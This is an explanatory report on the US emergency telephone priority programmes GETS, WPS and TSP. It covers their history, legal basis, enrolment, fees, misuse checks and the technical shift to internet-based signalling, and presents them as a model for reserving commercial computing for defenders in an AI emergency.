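# Emergency priority on commercial telephone networks in the United States, and its lessons for AI computing

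## What emergency telephone priority is and why it is arranged in advance

Emergency telephone priority lets people with urgent public duties use a commercial telephone network ahead of its other customers. The United States has three standing programs. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) covers landline calls, the Wireless Priority Service (WPS) covers mobile calls, and Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) sets the order in which telephone companies install and repair circuits. Private companies own the networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, manages the programs.

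Priority is available to people and organisations with national security or emergency preparedness (NS/EP) duties, known as NS/EP users. They can include state governors, fire chiefs and managers of power company repair crews.

The telephone schemes are relevant to AI because defenders facing a harmful AI system might need a lot of commercial computing within hours, while other customers want it too. Defensive priority would be a right, agreed before the crisis, to use that computing first. Telephone priority is a similar agreement, with a record of use in real emergencies since 1995.

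### Congestion and damage

Telephone companies build their networks for ordinary demand. On an ordinary day, about 99 percent of calls go through, according to *Emergency Communications* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In a disaster, calls can rise to ten times the normal level. Officials of the National Communications System, the federal body that then ran the priority schemes, told GAO that about nine in ten ordinary calls fail when the network is that congested.

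The estimate is the programme's own and may be more a calculation than a measurement, since a network with room for one in ten attempted calls will complete about one in ten. Call volume varies a good deal between real emergencies. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, it was about three times the usual level in the area, which was still enough to overload the local network.

This kind of congestion can occur even when all the equipment is working. A traditional telephone call holds a dedicated channel for as long as it lasts, and once every channel is taken, the next caller hears a fast busy signal or a recording that all circuits are busy. Mobile callers can run into the shortage even sooner because their phones must first get a radio channel from a nearby base station, which has a limited set of frequencies. GAO pointed out that Mother's Day has historically brought more calls than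 any other day of the year, and that text messages around midnight on New Year's Eve could overload mobile networks. An official managing an emergency at either time would face a crowded network.

Priority puts a caller first in line for the next free channel, so it does not help when a flood, fire or power cut has knocked out the channels themselves. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the National Communications System attributed most of the failed priority calls to damaged infrastructure rather than congestion. To get around such damage, it began a pilot programme in December 2007 for satellite phones, which do not depend on local lines and towers. It ended the pilot in May 2009, after the auditors had found little documentation of its purpose or how anyone would judge it.

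Damage to a network also causes congestion, because when a switch fails, its traffic moves to the surviving routes and crowds them. GETS helps with the congestion, since the network can route a GETS call around a blocked area or hand it to another company's long-distance network. Some working path must remain, though, including the caller's own connection and the other party's. TSP helps with the damage in a limited way. It determines whose line the existing crews repair first, but it doesn't add crews.

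### What each scheme gives its user

GETS gives users a better chance of completing a call across a crowded landline network. The user dials an access number from almost any telephone, enters a personal identification number (PIN) at the tone, and then enters the number they are calling. The priority is tied to the PIN, so an official can use it from a borrowed desk phone or a payphone.

WPS gives its user the next free radio channel in a crowded mobile area. The mobile company switches the service on for a particular phone, and the user traditionally starts it by dialling *272 before the number. The call may still meet congestion further along, so the National Communications System advised people to use WPS and GETS on the same call.

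TSP gives priority to circuits rather than individual calls. An organisation registers the circuits it cannot do without, such as the lines into an emergency operations centre, and if they fail, its telephone company must repair them before unregistered ones. TSP can also put a new line ahead of others waiting to be installed. *Priority Services*, CISA's current guide to the schemes, describes TSP as covering both voice and data circuits.

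### The terms that describe priority

Engineers count a call as complete if the other person answers, the phone rings unanswered, or the caller hears an ordinary busy signal. The call completion rate is the share of attempts that end in one of those ways. It measures the network's performance, so if the rate is 95 percent, the share of callers who spoke to someone will be lower.

A network can favour one call over another in gentler or harsher ways. Under queueing priority, an urgent request waits for the next free channel ahead of ordinary requests, while calls already in progress continue. An airline does this when it moves someone to the top of the standby list. Preemption ends a lower-priority call in progress to make room, as when an airline takes a seated passenger off the plane to free a seat. Degradation lowers the quality of the lower-priority use without ending it.

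Queueing priority can make callers who are not NS/EP users wait longer or fail to connect, while preemption can cut off a call already in progress. The American mobile scheme began with queueing alone. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telephone companies, stated in *Review of Rules and Requirements For Priority Services* (2022) that mobile companies may also preempt or degrade other traffic for NS/EP users, except for 911 emergency calls, though no rule requires them to.

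In TSP, provisioning means supplying a new service, including its wiring and equipment, as when an electricity company connects a new shop. Restoration means returning a failed service to use, as when the company reconnects the shop after a storm. Under the FCC's definition, a company that reroutes a service over a different path has restored it, even if it hasn't repaired the broken part.

### What has to happen before the emergency

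A network can favour an urgent call only if its equipment can distinguish it from other calls, so phone companies have to build in that ability beforehand. Someone also has to decide in advance who qualifies for priority. For GETS and WPS, programme staff check that an organisation performs a national security or emergency function, and a contact person there then chooses which of its people need access. In an emergency, the network checks only the PIN or the phone, and nobody has to justify the caller's need for priority.

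Priority is also arranged in advance for a legal reason. American telephone companies are common carriers, which may not discriminate unreasonably among customers, and a company that improvised a priority list during a disaster could have been accused of doing so. The FCC wrote the TSP and WPS rules largely to remove that worry.

How early a user must act depends on the scheme. GAO found that officials could approve new GETS and WPS subscribers during an emergency. This is possible because the changes to the networks, which take the most time, have already been made, and a new subscriber needs only a PIN or a setting on a phone. TSP is stricter. Users must request restoration priority before a service fails, according to CISA, and the programme office has up to 30 days to assign the authorisation code for each circuit. The user gives the code to the telephone company and must justify it again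 after three years.

Subscribers need practice as well as enrolment. The National Communications System included priority calling in training exercises because it was concerned that subscribers might not know how to use the services when they needed them.

### From the missile crisis to CISA

The National Communications System grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. According to the agency's anniversary booklet, *Forty Years of Service to the Nation* (2004), delays held up the American message accepting a Soviet offer to withdraw the missiles, and the United States stood ready to attack Cuba for almost 12 hours while it waited for a reply. This is the agency's own account of its founding, and GAO relied on the agency when it repeated the story in milder terms.

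President Kennedy founded the system by memorandum on 21 August 1963, initially to link the government's own communications. The memorandum, *Establishment of the National Communications System*, described a system consisting mainly of long-distance trunk lines that could serve one or more agencies. Giving officials priority on the public telephone network was not yet the system's main purpose.

That changed partly because of the breakup of AT&T. The company had monopolized the telephone industry for about 70 years, so the government had one firm to deal with in an emergency. The breakup, announced in 1982, meant it would have to deal with many. That same year, President Reagan set up a committee of industry chief executives to advise on emergency communications. On 3 April 1984, he signed Executive Order 12472, which gave the National Communications System a new charter and made it the place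 where government and industry would plan together. The FCC traces the present priority schemes to that order.

TSP came before GETS. The committee of chief executives had recommended a system for deciding whose circuits to install and repair first, and the FCC issued the rules on 17 November 1988. Planners had nuclear war in mind for both schemes, and GETS developed out of a project to keep a nationwide telephone service running under nuclear attack. Both have instead been used in bombings, storms and blackouts, which destroy far less of the network and leave more of it available for priority users.

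GETS had an early test in Oklahoma City, where a bomb destroyed a federal office building on 19 April 1995. SAIC, a government contractor, had reported on an exercise of the service seven weeks earlier, in its *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) Exercise Analysis Report* (1995), dated 28 February. During the emergency, users attempted 429 GETS calls and completed 291, or about 68 percent. The designers aimed for 90 percent, and GAO noted that results in the early years varied. The programme expects only one in ten ordinary calls to get through on a badly congested network, but that figure is for a tenfold overload. The overload in Oklahoma City was threefold, so comparing the two rates overstates the benefit of GETS. Measuring that benefit would require the completion rate for ordinary calls in the same place and hours.

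Mobile priority took longer. The idea dates from the mid-1990s, when mobile subscriptions were growing fast, and the FCC adopted rules for it in 2000 under the name Priority Access Service. The rules allowed mobile companies to offer priority but did not require them to. Officials still had no service to use when the attacks of 11 September 2001 came about a year later. The White House, through the National Security Council, then directed the National Communications System to create one, which became WPS.

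Responsibility for the schemes has since moved several times. The National Communications System moved from the Defense Department to the new Department of Homeland Security, which began work in March 2003. In 2012 President Obama's Executive Order 13618 replaced the 1984 order and dissolved the National Communications System after 49 years, but kept the priority schemes and put a programme office for them inside Homeland Security. The department's Office of Emergency Communications managed them for a time, according to DHS's *Office of Emergency Communications Communications Portfolio Management*, and CISA manages them now.

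The rules changed much more slowly than the management. Until its 2022 order, the FCC had not substantively updated the TSP rules since 1988 or the mobile rules since 2000, although telephone companies had spent much of that time moving from dedicated circuits to internet technology. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that in October 2026 CISA set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities while it rebuilds after staffing cuts.

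## Law, contracts and enrolment behind priority on private networks

Each of the three schemes has a different legal basis. Federal rules require telephone companies to offer TSP on traditional voice circuits. WPS is optional, but a mobile company that offers it must follow the FCC's rules. No FCC rules cover GETS, which telephone companies provide under contracts with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

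### What companies must do and what they may choose

The TSP duty applies to common carriers and to any company whose service connects to a common carrier's. It covers circuit-switched voice, the older kind of telephone service in which each call holds its own channel. Companies can choose whether to offer TSP for data, video and internet-based voice, but those that do must follow the same rules.

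CISA asked the FCC to make TSP compulsory for the newer services too. The FCC refused in its 2022 order, partly because some companies might not be able to prioritise all of them, and partly because it had proposed only a voluntary extension and had too little evidence on what a compulsory one would cost. CISA still tells the public that TSP "mandates" priority for voice and data circuits, which goes further than the FCC's rule. The difference will matter more as telephone companies retire the old circuits, because this shrinks the compulsory part of the scheme.

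Where the duty applies, it takes priority over a telephone company's commitments to its other customers. Many businesses pay for a service-level agreement, which commits the company to a certain standard of service or speed of repair. CISA tells organisations that companies must restore TSP circuits before circuits covered by these agreements, even if doing so breaches an agreement.

Mobile companies can choose whether to join WPS, and can leave after notifying DHS and their users. Participating companies may give the service only to people DHS has authorised, and must keep a "reasonable amount" of radio spectrum available to the public. The rules don't define that amount, and they leave much else to the contracts between DHS and each company, including how a user starts a priority call and whether the company will preempt other calls. The freedom to refuse has made little difference so far,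 since WPS works on all nationwide mobile networks, according to CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)*.

The FCC's part in GETS is very small. It approved the special area code 710 but has said that it does not regulate the service. One contract with Verizon, which dates from 1993 and covers both GETS and WPS, is worth $176 million over its latest ten-year term, according to HSToday's *Department of Homeland Security Renews Verizon Business’s 10-Year $176 Million Contract*.

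### Why favouring emergency users could have been illegal

Section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934 bans unreasonable preference by common carriers. Putting a fire chief's call ahead of a shopkeeper's in a disaster seems reasonable, but a company that did so on its own initiative would have had to wait until afterwards to settle whether the preference was reasonable under the Act.

The FCC dealt with this by approving the preference in advance in its rules. When it created TSP in 1988, it described the scheme's essential purpose as letting carriers respond to emergency requests without breaking section 202. It took the same approach to mobile calls in 2000, declaring that priority under its rules would be "prima facie lawful", meaning that a challenger would have to show otherwise. In 2022 it extended the assurance to mobile companies that preempt or degrade other calls for the sake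 of NS/EP users.

Section 202 applies only to services that the Act treats as common carriage. A company selling an internet-based service outside that category has no duty under section 202 to treat its customers alike, so it needs no exemption. The FCC made this point in 2022 and added that authorising priority for data and video was not strictly necessary.

The FCC wrote the authorisation anyway because DHS, the agency in charge of the scheme, had read the old rules differently. Those rules mentioned only voice calls, and DHS took this to mean that mobile companies were not allowed to offer priority for data, video or internet-based voice. The FCC thought this reading was wrong.

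### The proposal to replace the rules with contracts

When the FCC reopened its rules for TSP and WPS in 2020, it asked whether to abolish them. Both programs would then have worked as GETS does, through contracts between DHS and the companies. The FCC called this a "light touch" approach.

Most of the industry liked the idea, including AT&T, Verizon and the main trade associations for mobile, cable and landline companies. The industry's comments on related proposals suggest that companies wanted to be able to bargain over each obligation or decline it, as they can when they deal with DHS only by contract. CTIA, the mobile industry's association, objected to a rule that would have made companies follow any supplementary procedures DHS issued, arguing that DHS could use them to change the terms of a contract after signing it. Verizon and T-Mobile wanted clearer limits on the department's discretion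 so that companies could respond flexibly to new technical problems.

T-Mobile nevertheless disagreed with the others on the main question and asked the FCC to keep a limited set of rules. CISA also opposed abolition. It argued that companies would lose their liability protection under section 202 and would then be unlikely to offer priority. It added that it had no basis for making contracts with TSP providers, because it had no contracts with them at the time.

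The FCC sided with CISA and kept the rules. It found that nobody had identified a fundamental problem with them, and that both schemes had grown without major disruption. It accepted that uncertainty about liability might discourage companies from taking part, and it expected changing the rules to add to DHS's costs and administrative work.

GETS weakens the liability argument. Telephone companies have given GETS callers priority since the 1990s with no FCC rules to protect them, and the FCC did not explain why the same risk would drive them out of TSP or WPS. A better argument for the TSP rules is that a contract binds only the companies that sign it. A single circuit may cross several companies' networks, and the rules require each company to pass the circuit's priority level on to its subcontractors and to the carriers it connects with. Without them, DHS would need a contract with every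 company on the circuit's route to get the same result.

Contracts seem better at producing information. DHS collects data from the mobile companies on how much people use WPS and how well it performs. It has no equivalent for TSP, and it asked the FCC to make companies report how quickly they installed and repaired TSP circuits in disaster areas, to compare them with ordinary circuits. The companies replied that reporting during a disaster would take staff away from repairs. Some also warned that companies might avoid the new duty by withdrawing from the FCC's voluntary system for reporting outages. The FCC declined to impose the requirement and suggested that DHS might get the data by contract. CISA had no TSP contracts, but the FCC pointed out that CISA had identified no law against making them.

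Under the FCC's rules, TSP users and companies must follow DHS's supplementary policies and procedures that are consistent with those rules. The FCC removed the equivalent requirement for WPS because DHS already sets out its procedures in the contracts.

The FCC also had to decide how its WPS rules apply to FirstNet, a national mobile network for first responders that Congress created in 2012 with its own priority system. AT&T, which runs the network, did not want the WPS rules to interfere with FirstNet's rankings. T-Mobile argued that WPS subscribers should get the same treatment on every network, including FirstNet. The FCC decided that its rules do not govern how FirstNet ranks its own users, but that FirstNet must follow them if it chooses to offer WPS.

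### The president's war powers

Section 706 of the Communications Act gives the president emergency powers over communications in wartime. Both sets of FCC rules state that these powers can override them.

While the war powers are in effect, the president could extend the compulsory part of TSP to companies that are not common carriers. The usual limit on a company's duties, that it has to install or repair only the portions of a service it has agreed to supply, would no longer apply. DHS could replace the normal procedure for assigning TSP priorities. For WPS, the FCC would no longer be the final judge of disputes over who gets priority.

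The rules contain little about who would take over. In 2019, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, submitted a draft on behalf of DHS under which the White House would have run WPS during that time. The FCC left descriptions of the White House's role out of its final rules because, it said, executive agencies get their powers from statutes and executive orders, not the FCC.

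TSP users can justify a separate priority in advance for each of three periods: peacetime or crisis, attack, and recovery after an attack. If an organisation doesn't do this, its peacetime priority carries over. The FCC requires companies to apply the TSP rules every day so that they are ready when needed. A president who invoked section 706 would therefore already have a working list of priority circuits, and companies would be used to following it.

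### How an organisation joins

An organisation applying for GETS or WPS must show that it carries out at least one of five functions: national security leadership; maintaining the country's defences and warning the public of attack; public health and safety; public welfare and the economy; and disaster recovery. Its individual subscribers must also have a role in planning for or responding to emergencies.

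Organisations that were hard to classify needed a sponsor, which could be the National Communications System, one of its 24 member agencies, or their state or local emergency management agency. In 2009, GAO gave chemical suppliers, broadcasters and housing shelters as examples of such organisations.

CISA's service centre reviews an application within five business days, according to the agency's *How to Enroll in Priority Telecommunications*. Once the application is approved, the organisation's point of contact requests access for particular people. A subscription can also belong to a position staffed in shifts, such as a watch post or command centre, so that whoever is on duty can use it. DHS has listed police dispatch rooms, pumping stations and command vehicles among the places that may qualify for GETS.

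The point of contact handles most of the administration after that. In 2009 this person taught subscribers to use the services, reported changes of name or job, checked the monthly record of calls, and had to confirm once a year that every subscriber was still eligible. The National Communications System would try for 90 days to get this confirmation and could cancel the accounts if none came. NTIA's draft would have put yearly checks of WPS users into the FCC's rules. The final rules require only that users cooperate with checks when DHS asks for them, so the yearly timetable is programme policy.

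TSP has more requirements, and each circuit must meet them. State and local governments, private companies and foreign governments need a federal agency to sponsor their requests. The sponsor checks that the circuit supports an emergency function and recommends a decision to DHS. The FCC sponsors 911 call centres, according to its *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) Program*. An organisation that cannot find a sponsor may apply directly to DHS if it documents its attempts and the reasons for each refusal.

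An organisation that wants to keep its TSP priority has to renew the assignment every three years, whereas a GETS or WPS account continues until somebody cancels it.

In 2022 the FCC also relaxed its rule on who can request a new TSP circuit ahead of other customers' orders. Previously, a senior official, such as the head of a federal agency or a general, had to make the request. NTIA reported that these officials were often unavailable and seldom knew much about the circuit, which caused needless delay. An official can now make the request if they understand the circuit's purpose, can approve the spending and are responsible for the organisation's telecommunications.

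Lists of priority users are sensitive. The full GETS and WPS subscriber database was classified when GAO examined it. In 2022, the FCC accepted that a collection of TSP records could endanger national security if leaked, because the records would show which circuits the country most needs. Companies must now store these records securely and tell the FCC and DHS if anyone tries to force them to disclose the records, normally before they hand anything over.

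### The five levels of mobile priority

Every WPS subscriber has one of five levels. The FCC's rules give examples of who belongs in each, though DHS makes the decision in individual cases. (CISA's web page says that the FCC assigns the levels, which doesn't match the FCC's own account.)

| Level | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executive leadership and policy makers | The president, the secretary of defense, state governors, mayors, county commissioners and their supporting staff; a few technicians essential to restoring mobile networks |
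| 2 | Disaster response and military command | Managers of emergency operations centres, National Guard leaders, local emergency managers, federal intelligence and diplomatic staff |
| 3 | Public health, safety and law enforcement | Police, firefighters, ambulance crews, search and rescue teams, hospital staff |
| 4 | Public services, utilities and public welfare | Army Corps of Engineers, power and water companies, transport, financial services |
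| 5 | Disaster recovery | Staff who manage medical recovery, run emergency shelters or carry out detailed damage assessments |

WPS users at all five priority levels come ahead of ordinary callers. According to CISA, mobile companies rank these users against each other by level only when congestion is extreme.

The ranking depends more on responsibility for decisions than on closeness to danger. A county commissioner, for example, shares the top level with the president and outranks a paramedic. The technicians are a sensible exception, because everyone's calls depend on a working mobile network.

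NTIA's draft would have required users to ask for the lowest priority level that met their needs, and would have limited the top level to the "minimum number" of senior staff. The final rules have neither restriction, and they include the staff who support each official. The FCC also widened eligibility under the rules by removing wording that had limited WPS to "key personnel" and people in "leadership positions", and by adding hospital and financial staff. DHS was already enrolling both groups before the rules changed.

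A user who is unhappy with a decision has 30 days to appeal to DHS, and then another 30 days to take the dispute to the FCC. NTIA had proposed requiring DHS to answer within 90 days, but the final WPS rules set no deadline. Even with that deadline, a user would have to settle a dispute well before an emergency for the appeal to help.

### Who pays, and what the fees did to enrolment

In 2009 GETS was free to join and cost 7 to 10 cents a minute to use. WPS cost up to $10 per phone to activate, up to $4.50 per phone each month, and 75 cents a minute for priority calls. An agency with 100 phones could therefore pay $1,000 for activation and $5,400 a year in monthly fees, excluding call charges.

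A survey commissioned by the National Communications System in 2006 found that cost was the largest obstacle to joining WPS. GAO interviewed officials from 37 state and local bodies, and at least a third of them said the fees affected how much they participated. Ohio's emergency management agency had not joined WPS because it lacked the money, even though it considered mobile priority more useful for its staff than landline priority.

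Enrolment among senior officials fits this explanation. GAO reported that 43 governors subscribed to GETS and 8 to WPS. Of the 56 state and territorial homeland security advisers, 24 had GETS and 10 had WPS. Federal agencies had also been slower to take up WPS than GETS. Of the 71 officials responsible for keeping their federal agencies running through an emergency, 56 had GETS in 2008 and 31 had WPS.

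The totals suggest that the fees burdened smaller governments most. In April 2009, federal bodies had about one and a half GETS subscribers for each WPS subscriber, while state and local governments had more than five.

| Subscribers, April 2009 | GETS | WPS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Federal government | 104,391 | 67,222 |
| State government | 25,969 | 4,464 |
| Local government | 48,348 | 9,054 |
| Tribal government | 82 | 4 |
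| Industry | 47,509 | 12,010 |
| Other organisations | 1,315 | 66 |
| Total | 227,614 | 92,820 |

Price may not explain the whole gap, since GETS started several years earlier and WPS depended on each mobile company upgrading its network. But the survey and the interviews both point to cost, and a governor's office with GETS had already shown that it wanted some kind of priority.

DHS and the White House budget office considered a federal subsidy to reduce the fees but doubted that the government could keep paying for it. The mobile companies said they needed the fees to run the service, though some included WPS in larger packages for their customers.

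CISA now states that WPS is free to join and use, and CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS)* gives the same terms for landline priority. WPS subscribers still pay for their phones and ordinary mobile plans. TSP remains a paid service. Its users may owe a set-up fee and a monthly charge for each circuit, plus the actual cost of installing or repairing it. The amounts depend on the telephone company's published rates or its contract with the customer.

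### How many people have priority

By 2022 WPS, the mobile scheme, had more than 606,000 subscribers, over six times as many as in 2009. GETS had grown by less than 50%, to just over 330,600. WPS had been much smaller than GETS and was now nearly twice its size. Cheaper access may have contributed, but during those years people were also giving up landlines and DHS was admitting new kinds of users, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of the growth came from price.

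TSP covered about 365,000 active circuits in 2022. The FCC put the number of enrolled organisations at more than 2,000, but that figure came from a 2015 budget document.

These appear to be the latest public counts. CISA does not routinely publish enrolment figures and considers requests for them on a need-to-know basis. The schemes are still open to new members. In *The Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Reminds Enrolled Users* (2026), a notice about Winter Storm Fern in January, the FCC encouraged organisations that might qualify to consider joining.

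It is hard to say how many subscribers would be too many. The National Communications System estimated in 2009 that 2 million to 10 million people did work critical in an emergency, and that the network could support up to 2 million priority subscribers. It aimed for 2 million GETS subscribers and thought its goal for WPS might be about 225,000. GETS has stayed far below its goal, but by 2022 WPS had well over twice as many subscribers as that goal of 225,000.

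Congestion is local, so the estimate of 2 million does not resolve the question. A few thousand subscribers calling at once from the same part of a city could compete for the same radio channels, even if the national network had spare capacity. NTIA's draft would have partly addressed this by limiting the number of WPS users to what the infrastructure could support without materially reducing the public's share. The final rules set no such limit and require only that a reasonable amount of spectrum be left for everyone else.

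Eligibility has become quite broad. CISA now offers the services to staff from executives to field workers, at all levels of government, in non-governmental organisations and in 16 sectors of the economy. The InfraGard National Members Alliance advertises free GETS and WPS to all members of InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and the private sector. Belonging to an association is a looser requirement than having a particular job in an emergency, though CISA may still check each person's role.

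### Evidence of misuse

Telephone companies look for fraud on priority calls much as they do on ordinary ones. They watch for signs such as very long calls or one PIN in use on several telephones at once. These checks produced 45 reports of possible fraud in 2008. The National Communications System investigated and concluded that all the calls were legitimate. Authorised subscribers had triggered most of the reports by testing the service or taking part in exercises.

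That is reassuring about stolen PINs, but less so about subscribers who use priority for calls that could wait, since a call of ordinary length from an authorized user would not look suspicious. The checks might also miss someone who had left the job that made them eligible.

GAO checked whether former officials still had accounts. It examined 85 subscriber records and found that the National Communications System had generally followed its procedures. The accounts of former members of the 109th Congress, which ended in January 2007, had all been closed. But 4 of 15 people who had recently headed federal departments and agencies still had working accounts. GAO had drawn the records in August 2008, and those four accounts stayed open until July 2009, after the auditors had pointed them out.

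GAO did not choose its sample at random, so the rate of 4 in 15 may not hold for all subscribers. It picked these groups because their departures were public knowledge and easy for the programme to notice. An ordinary manager's change of job is less visible, and the programme depends on the point of contact to report it. The National Communications System said that it would check accounts more often when administrations changed, which would help with political appointees but not with the much larger number of subscribers in state and local government and industry.

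GAO thought any fraud would probably do little harm, because the schemes had far fewer subscribers than they could support and most users outside the federal government paid for their own calls. Calls are now free, so the second reason no longer holds, and organisations have lost a financial reason to close accounts they don't need. However, CISA's *Become a GETS/WPS Point of Contact for Your Organization* still makes the point of contact responsible for reviewing GETS use every month.

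## Priority for landline calls and the move to internet-based networks

GETS calls get priority through software in the telephone companies' equipment. The companies are replacing that equipment with internet technology that does not recognise the old priority signals, so the government has been paying them to rebuild the priority features. The estimated cost of the voice part alone is $868 million, according to GAO's 2026 *DHS Annual Assessment*.

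### One call from start to finish

Suppose an emergency manager wants to call a hospital in another city while the networks at both ends are congested. The manager first needs a dial tone, according to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) Frequently Asked Questions*, so the call cannot start on a dead line.

The manager then dials the universal access number, 710-NCS-GETS. No ordinary number begins with 710, so a switch (the equipment that connects one line to another) can identify a GETS call from its first three digits. The call must reach AT&T, T-Mobile or Verizon, the three long-distance companies that check PINs for the service. An ordinary long-distance call goes to the caller's own company, and the caller hears a fast busy signal or a recording if every channel on the way is busy. A GETS call can go to another of the three companies if the first is unavailable.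 Subscribers also have toll-free numbers that connect directly to a particular company. If the local network cannot reach any of the three, the call fails before the PIN check.

At the tone, the manager enters the PIN from a GETS card and then the hospital's number. The extra digits are easy to mistype under pressure. CISA offers a smartphone app, PTS Dialer, that enters the access number and PIN automatically. According to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service*, the app significantly reduces dialling errors.

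If the system that checks PINs breaks down, GETS calls go through without a check. Anyone who dialled the access number could then get priority, but the alternative would be to lock out every legitimate user during an emergency. For a short failure this seems the right choice, since most people have no reason to try the number.

GAO and CISA say priority starts once the system accepts the PIN. But some special handling must begin earlier, because the call has to cross the local network to reach that system.

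The call now carries a priority marking, and the long-distance company looks for a route to the hospital's city. If every channel on the usual route is busy, the GETS call waits up to 30 seconds for the next free channel, while an ordinary call fails at once. The company can also send the GETS call around the blocked area, or pass it to the second or third long-distance company if its own network is too crowded. The call fails if no channel comes free in time and the other routes are full or damaged.

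When a disaster overloads a city's network, engineers can block a share of ordinary incoming calls close to where they start, so that calls unlikely to go through don't tie up channels along the way. GETS calls are exempt from these controls.

Finally, the call reaches the local network that serves the hospital. The hospital's phone rings as usual, and the person who answers can't tell that it is a priority call. If the line is in use, the manager hears a busy signal, because GETS does not interrupt calls. If the manager is calling someone's mobile phone, CISA says GETS gives the call "some priority" on networks that support WPS. A manager calling from a mobile phone also needs WPS to get priority on the first radio link.

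GAO noted in 2009 that subscribers could not use GETS to call toll-free numbers. Subscribers need permission in advance to make international calls, which get priority only on the American part of the route.

### The marking that switches read

After the PIN check, a call may pass through switches that belong to several other companies, and each switch needs a way to tell it apart from ordinary calls. Traditional telephone networks set up calls with messages sent separately from the callers' voices, using a protocol called Signalling System 7 (SS7). The American standard T1.631 defines a marking, High Probability of Completion (HPC), that identifies a call as NS/EP in the message that sets it up.

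If a switch has the right software, it reads the marking and applies the queueing and routing features. Otherwise, it handles the call as an ordinary one, which may still get through but has no priority at that point on its route.

Work on the marking began with NSTAC, the committee of industry chief executives that President Reagan set up. In December 1990 it concluded that the government needed a programme to help emergency calls get through. After later inquiries, it favoured a common standard that would let a network give preference to individual calls, and it formed a group to help the government win approval for it.

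The government had meanwhile been working on the Nationwide Emergency Telecommunications Service, which required a large investment in special government equipment. The White House asked for an expert review in March 1991, according to a 2017 report on priority services by the FCC's advisory council on communications security. The reviewers recommended using the public network instead, partly to save money and partly to keep up with new technology. The White House approved the new design, GETS, that December.

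GETS opened in 1995 but was not fully deployed until 30 September 2001, almost ten years after its approval and 19 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The telephone companies had to install the features in local and long-distance networks across the country, and equipment from different companies had to read the marking the same way.

In 1993 the White House asked the National Communications System to examine with NSTAC whether GETS violated the ban on undue preference, and the agency took the question to the FCC. The FCC replied that it did not need to rule because GETS was already covered by lawful tariffs, which are the published terms on which a telephone company sells a service. Those tariffs may help explain why GETS has operated without FCC rules.

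### How much congestion GETS can handle

According to CISA, the designers' 90 percent target applies when call volume is eight times the network's normal capacity. At that volume, a network that treated all calls alike would complete only about 12.5 percent of them.

GETS can do so much better only because priority calls are a small share of the total. Even if the network gave every channel to GETS users, it could complete 90 percent of their calls only if they made no more than about 14 percent of all attempts. The advisory council cited an estimate that up to 15 million people, about 5 percent of the population, might need priority in a pandemic, which is far more than the number of GETS users. If those people called three times as often as everyone else, they would come close to the limit and leave almost no channels for the public.

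The 30-second queue works best on large routes, where calls end more often. On a route with 24 channels and calls that last three minutes on average, a channel comes free about every seven and a half seconds. If calls end at random, a single waiting GETS call has about a 98 percent chance of getting a channel within 30 seconds. On a route with six channels, the chance is about 63 percent. The chance also falls if other GETS calls are ahead in the queue, or if people stay on the line longer than usual because of the emergency.

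CISA states that GETS has "consistently met or exceeded" its target in actual emergencies, but the results from Oklahoma City in 1995, when the service was new, were well below that target.

### Why internet technology breaks the old arrangement

On a circuit-switched network, a call either gets a channel or fails. Equipment on a packet-switched network instead cuts the speech into small packets of data, sends them separately over links shared with other traffic, and reassembles them at the other end.

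GAO pointed out that sending calls as packets could help in an emergency, because packets can take different routes around a crowded or damaged area. But a crowded link can delay or lose packets, so a call may connect and then break up. Priority on internet-based networks therefore has to cover the packets that carry the conversation as well as the request to start the call.

The old marking can't preserve a call's priority on internet-based networks by itself, because it belongs to SS7 and these networks usually set up calls with a different protocol, the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP). Unless engineers define an equivalent marking and install software that acts on it, a GETS call loses its priority when it enters such a network. Users might not notice until the network is full, because the call would still go through when there was spare capacity.

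NSTAC warned that internet-based networks might not support the features that GETS relies on. The National Communications System asked private companies what they could offer instead. GAO found in 2006 that none had a priority service to sell and that they did not agree on a standard way to provide one.

GAO attributed part of the difficulty to the internet protocol. IPv4, the version in common use, did not guarantee priority delivery, and GAO thought its successor, IPv6, might help. But a newer protocol would not have been enough. Both versions allow a packet to be marked for better treatment, but the mark has an effect only if the companies along the route have agreed to honour it.

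As a first practical step, DHS had the gateways, the equipment where two networks meet, upgraded in the mid-2000s to translate priority signals between the circuit and packet formats. A call could then start on an old network and cross a new one without losing its priority marking, but the new network still needed its own software to act on the translated signal.

### Marking an internet call and proving that the marking is genuine

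In 2006, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published RFC 4412, a standard for marking priority in SIP. It adds a line called the Resource-Priority header to the message that sets up a call. The header names a priority scheme and a level within it. Two of the schemes are "ets", for emergency telecommunications, and "wps", for wireless priority. Each has five levels, from 0 (highest) to 4 (lowest). Equipment that does not support the header normally ignores it, so companies still have to prepare their networks in advance.

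The header covers call setup. Telephone companies have had to add the other GETS features separately. The advisory council's list of features for the new core networks includes alternate routing, user authentication, exemption from network controls and measures to protect call quality.

A header is a line of text, so a dishonest sender could add one to an ordinary call. RFC 8443, which the task force published in 2018, provides a way to detect this. A company authorized to approve priority uses a secret key to digitally sign the priority marking, the two telephone numbers and the time. The receiving company checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if somebody has changed the marking or copied the signature onto a call between other numbers. American telephone companies use a similar method against faked caller ID.

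A valid signature shows which company vouched for the call, but not that the caller is entitled to priority, because someone with a stolen PIN could place a properly signed call. The old SS7 messages also cannot carry the signature, so a call that crosses a circuit-switched section can arrive without it.

SS7 has serious security problems of its own. In November 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published a 2022 CISA report that it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The report described critical weaknesses in SS7 and in Diameter, a newer signalling protocol, and EPIC says attackers are exploiting those in SS7. This does not mean that anyone has forged a GETS marking, but a company that receives one over SS7 cannot safely treat it as proof that another company has checked the caller. Forged markings could also harm genuine users if there were many of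 them, because the false priority calls would compete with real ones for the same channels.

### Rebuilding priority for voice calls

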